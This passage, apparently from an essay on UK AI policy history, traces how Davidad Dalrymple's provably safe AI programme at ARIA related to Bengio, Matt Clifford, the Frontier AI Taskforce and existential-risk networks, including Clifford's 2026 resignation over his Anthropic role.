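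Bengio's interim report uses "safe by design" ambiguously, as the Bletchley papers do. In its discussion of safety engineering, designing for safety might mean limiting how long someone can talk to a chatbot. A few pages later, "safe-by-design" refers to research that might produce quantitative guarantees.

In the coalition paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also admitted that the main technical problems were unsolved, so it was broadly consistent with the interim report, but the two documents differed in purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted much more money and attention for proof, while the report listed it as one line of research among many. The government's discussion paper for Bletchley had already covered formal verification. The interim report added that researchers were actively trying to achieve quantitative guarantees.

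### Whether Bengio brought the idea into government

Bengio joined a programme that ARIA had already funded. Dalrymple had published his plan, and ARIA had chosen him, before Bengio's Taskforce appointment became public. ARIA promised the £59 million nearly four months before it announced Bengio's post. Bengio may have encouraged Dalrymple privately after they met at Bletchley, and the programme's reading list included Bengio's essay, but neither would make him the source of the plan or the funding.

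Bengio's influence on Whitehall is harder to judge. He chaired the official report that discussed quantitative guarantees, but Dalrymple and Russell also advised on it, and any of the three could have suggested the passage. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its chair or of any government, and the passage is too cautious to look like advocacy.

From August 2024, Bengio was both chairing a neutral survey of AI safety research and helping to direct a programme devoted to one of the approaches it covered. The survey's interim report was already out, and the full version was presented in Paris in February 2025. The UK government said that neither government nor industry had influenced its content. In such a small field, a leading expert with no preferred approach would have been hard to find, and readers could at least learn of Bengio's preference from ARIA's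 announcement.

Bengio's appointment gave ARIA a Turing Award winner who could help the programme attract researchers and attention. AISI had also worked with him, but on a summary of other people's research. ARIA was the only British body that gave him a job promoting safety guarantees, and it had already decided to fund them.

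## Matt Clifford, Number 10 and the existential-risk networks

Between July 2022 and November 2023, Matt Clifford became chair of ARIA, helped design the Taskforce and represented the Prime Minister in preparations for the Bletchley summit. He is the obvious candidate for having brought guaranteed safe AI from ARIA into Whitehall, if any one person did. The idea could also have reached government through the academics, charities, donors and online forums concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). Some critics believed these networks had captured the government's AI policy.

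Overlapping jobs and acquaintances are weak evidence of influence, so each link needs a grade. A link is documented if a participant or a document records it. It is plausible if people had a good opportunity to pass the idea on but there is no record that they did, and unsupported if there is little evidence beyond a shared interest in AI risk.

### What Clifford's posts allowed him to do

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses. He had served on the council of Innovate UK, a public funder of business research, before becoming ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He told his newsletter's readers that the ARIA post was part-time and non-executive, and that he would keep running his company full-time. He already knew Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive,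 who had been a guest on his podcast long before they expected to work together.

| Post | When he held it | What it let him do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of ARIA | From July 2022; resigned in September 2026 | Lead the board and appoint its later executive members, but not choose programmes |
| Adviser on the Taskforce | Spring 2023 | Help ministers design it until they found a leader |
| Vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | Announced on 7 September 2023; continued under AISI | Give advice |
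| Prime Minister's representative for the summit | In post by 7 September 2023 | Help prepare the summit, including its guest list |
| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | From January 2025 until later that year | Advise the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary, and bring together a team from Number 10 and DSIT |

None of these posts gave Clifford formal power to fund Dalrymple or set the Taskforce's research methods. His informal influence is harder to measure. When he and Gur appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2025, Gur thanked him for his help with ARIA's "interface with Government". Clifford said that ARIA usually reached other departments through the DSIT officials who sponsored it. The Taskforce was also part of DSIT, so ARIA had a documented route to the Taskforce's department. Clifford, ARIA's chair, also advised the Taskforce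 directly.

Dalrymple's ideas could plausibly have reached government by one of these routes, but neither man told the committee that they had. Gur said he had at first kept ARIA a little too distant from policy and regulation, because nobody there was an elected official, and had changed his mind after seeing how much its neurotechnology programme could offer regulators. While ARIA kept that distance, it probably wasn't pressing the Taskforce to adopt one of its research ideas. Clifford could still have mentioned Dalrymple's work in conversation without anyone at ARIA asking him to.

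ARIA also had a group of outside advisers, including the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Gur told MPs that they had no part in running the agency and did not see its confidential information. He had recruited them mainly to show researchers how ambitious ARIA was.

### What Clifford said about AI risk and proof

In June 2023, Clifford told TalkTV that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", referring to cyber and biological weapons (The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). He also warned that people might struggle to control very powerful systems unless governments regulated AI producers globally.

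Clifford said afterwards that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. In the interview, he had called the idea that AI would overtake human intelligence within two years the "bullish end of the spectrum", Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported.

Clifford clearly took catastrophic misuse seriously. His concern about weapons fits quite well with the Taskforce's decision to test models, because testers can find out whether an existing model would help someone make a weapon. He proposed global regulation as the remedy, and he doesn't mention mathematical proof in any of these reports.

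Clifford had two good opportunities to discuss provable safety at the 2025 hearing. When Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, asked whether Britain could specialise in making the safest AI, he praised the AI Security Institute's 80 or more machine learning researchers. When Allison Gardner asked about AI assurance, he mentioned the Institute again. Gur described Dalrymple's programme only after that. Clifford may have been leaving individual programmes to the chief executive, as ARIA's board did. But he does not seem to have said anything publicly about provable safety or why ARIA chose Dalrymple, so the claim that he championed either is unsupported.

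Clifford's best-documented contribution to guaranteed safe AI may have been unintentional. He helped organise the Bletchley summit, which Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark credited with helping to bring about their 2024 coalition paper.

### His move to Anthropic

Clifford's overlapping roles caused little formal trouble until 2026. When he took the unpaid post of AI Opportunities Adviser, he declared his outside interests and agreed safeguards with DSIT's most senior official. The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the government had published them (*Matt Clifford*, 2025).

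On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He would remain chair of ARIA. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he said that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how their societies used AI, and that he believed Anthropic took this seriously.

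ARIA's parent department had already approved the arrangement. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told MPs that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain any advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

Chi Onwurah, whose Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had questioned him in 2025, called his plan to keep both jobs a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, because ARIA invested public money in research that often involved AI. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would protect commercially valuable information, and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having the person step out of certain decisions.

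ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic. It held commercial licences with the company and other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had not taken part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them.

Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September, four days after announcing the new job. The *Guardian* reported that senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said he did not want his work at Anthropic to become a distraction. The next day Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent the Business Secretary six questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked the government to publish its assessment and advice, and asked whether it would review the rules on moving between senior public roles and large technology companies. He also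 complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic in that time, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald described these measures in some detail and asked officials to consider strengthening the process. But he did not explain why officials had thought the August safeguards were enough, or answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve.

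The Next Web noted that nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety, and a job he took in 2026 is not evidence that he favoured a company or a research method in 2023. The dispute matters here mainly because it showed how the government usually handled conflicts of interest, which was to keep one person in several roles and have him step aside when they clashed. Stepping aside can prevent a chair from voting on a contract, but it is much less useful for tracing what someone with several public roles mentioned to colleagues, which is the difficulty in establishing Clifford's part in the history of guaranteed safe AI.

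### Number 10 and the officials who built the Taskforce

According to Time, Clifford and his colleagues modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. He told the magazine that governments had established ways of communicating with one another but, until 2023, had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. He was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and thought he could help.

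This account fits the Taskforce's early work. Its designers wanted a small team that could move quickly and talk to the AI companies, which soon promised it access to their models. The vaccine precedent showed the designers how to organise the work, but not whether to test AI systems or prove properties of them.

Number 10 also had a direct link to the Frontier AI Taskforce through Ollie Ilott. The Taskforce announced in September 2023 that Ilott had become its director after leading the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the civil servants who support a Prime Minister on home affairs. He would have known how to get a decision from Number 10, and probably what Sunak wanted from the summit. His appointment is not evidence of where Sunak's views on AI came from.

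James Phillips, who worked at Number 10 under Boris Johnson, described in detail how the history of the American agency ARPA had shaped the plans for ARIA. Sunak's advisers do not seem to have left a similar account of what they read about AI or whom they consulted. Ian Hogarth explained why he was worried about AI, but he drew his reasons largely from conversations with company founders. Somebody in Number 10 may have read Dalrymple's plan on an internet forum, but there is no evidence of this.

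In March 2024 Clifford told Jordan Schneider, in *Matt Clifford*, about visiting China before the summit. He said the risks that people there wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. For example, when staff at the Beijing Academy of AI presented their thinking on safety, they talked about autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help. ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners, had been testing models for the same ability.

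Clifford evidently knew the forum's usual list of risks well enough to recognise it in Beijing, but this does not show that he knew its proposals for mathematical proof. He also said he did not know how much of the resemblance was "causal". The Chinese researchers might have read the forum, read the same papers as its members, or reached similar conclusions by themselves. If Clifford could not tell after meeting them, similar wording in two British documents is not enough to show that one influenced the other.

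### Oxford, the donors and the forums

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford has the strongest documented link to ARIA, because Dalrymple was a fellow there when the agency began looking for programme directors. The host of The Gradient podcast described his subject at Oxford as technical AI safety. His plan drew on the work of Eric Drexler, another Oxford researcher. ARIA then hired Dalrymple and funded a version of the plan.

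There is much less evidence of a link between the institute and Number 10. Members of the institute recommended formal verification to a parliamentary committee in 2020, three years before Sunak's Taskforce existed, but no known document connects their submission with his advisers. A different public body hired somebody from Oxford, but that does not mean his former colleagues were advising Number 10.

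Effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do the most good, could have helped through its donors, who have paid for a lot of research on AI risk, and through its members, who share news about jobs. The job news is more relevant to ARIA. Dalrymple, or somebody who knew him, could plausibly have seen the advertisement for programme directors on the movement's forum. The claim that donors influenced ARIA's choice is unsupported, and Safeguarded AI did not need their money because ARIA paid for it from public funds.

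The forums helped more with developing the plan than with taking it to ministers. Dalrymple published it on one, answered objections there and found people willing to explain it to others. After ARIA hired him, researchers also got news from the agency through the forums. In *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, simeon c (2024) told LessWrong readers about the programme thesis the day after the date it carries, calling it the most comprehensive public account of Dalrymple's agenda so far. simeon c expected Dalrymple to award between £10 million and £50 million over three years.

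A post like this could have helped ARIA find applicants for its first funding call, which opened that April. The post came too late to affect Dalrymple's appointment, the creation of the Taskforce or the summit.

### The accusation that they had captured policy

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that by October 2023 critics were attacking the summit for its narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus. He thought Sunak still deserved credit for trying to lead on a subject that mattered to Britain. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report in which critics argued that Clifford had too much influence for someone unelected. They also argued that he focused on AI safety, which they associated with threats to human survival, at the expense of more immediate problems such as biased or inaccurate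 systems.

The critics had some good evidence that the Taskforce drew on a narrow circle. Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board, and several of its partners, including ARC Evals, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, worked on deception or loss of control. Hogarth had not disputed Baroness Harding's complaint that the board had nobody from civil society.

But the same board included the head of GCHQ and two other national security officials, who had professional reasons to worry about cyber-attacks and biological weapons. The summit's official attendance list also included 46 academic and civil society bodies, although attendance doesn't show who set the agenda. Clifford himself seems to have been interested in more than extinction, since he later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations included building data centres faster.

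The accusation of capture combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people worried about existential risk persuaded ministers to take extreme dangers seriously, and the second is that they also persuaded ministers to support mathematical proof as the remedy.

The timing gives the first claim some support. In April 2023 ministers described the Taskforce mainly as a way to get more use out of AI, but by June safety research had become a key focus. By then, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter comparing "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Policymakers were panicking when Sunak announced the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

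The networks therefore plausibly helped to change ministers' priorities. Their public campaigning is well documented, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Company executives had also signed the letter, and the companies were in direct contact with the government. ChatGPT had made the technology's progress obvious to people who had never heard of effective altruism, and Hogarth said ministers were receiving briefings about security risks.

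Although ministers were worried, they adopted few of the policies that campaigners wanted, which also counts against the idea that campaigners had captured policy. The Future of Life Institute had asked for compulsory licences and a ban on releasing systems that failed an audit. Sunak's government instead published a voluntary guide for companies and created an institute that could test models but not block their release.

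The second claim has even less support. Max Tegmark thought only proof could control highly intelligent AI, but even he asked ministers for audits. The organisations closest to the existential-risk debate shared Dalrymple's fears but mostly brought the Taskforce different methods: tests of dangerous abilities, studies of deception and ways of monitoring models.

Dalrymple promoted guaranteed-safe AI to a public body, ARIA, which hired him after an open competition. There is no comparable record of anyone promoting it to Number 10. Even the co-author who had done much to explain the plan online was unwilling to recommend it to policymakers without a working prototype.
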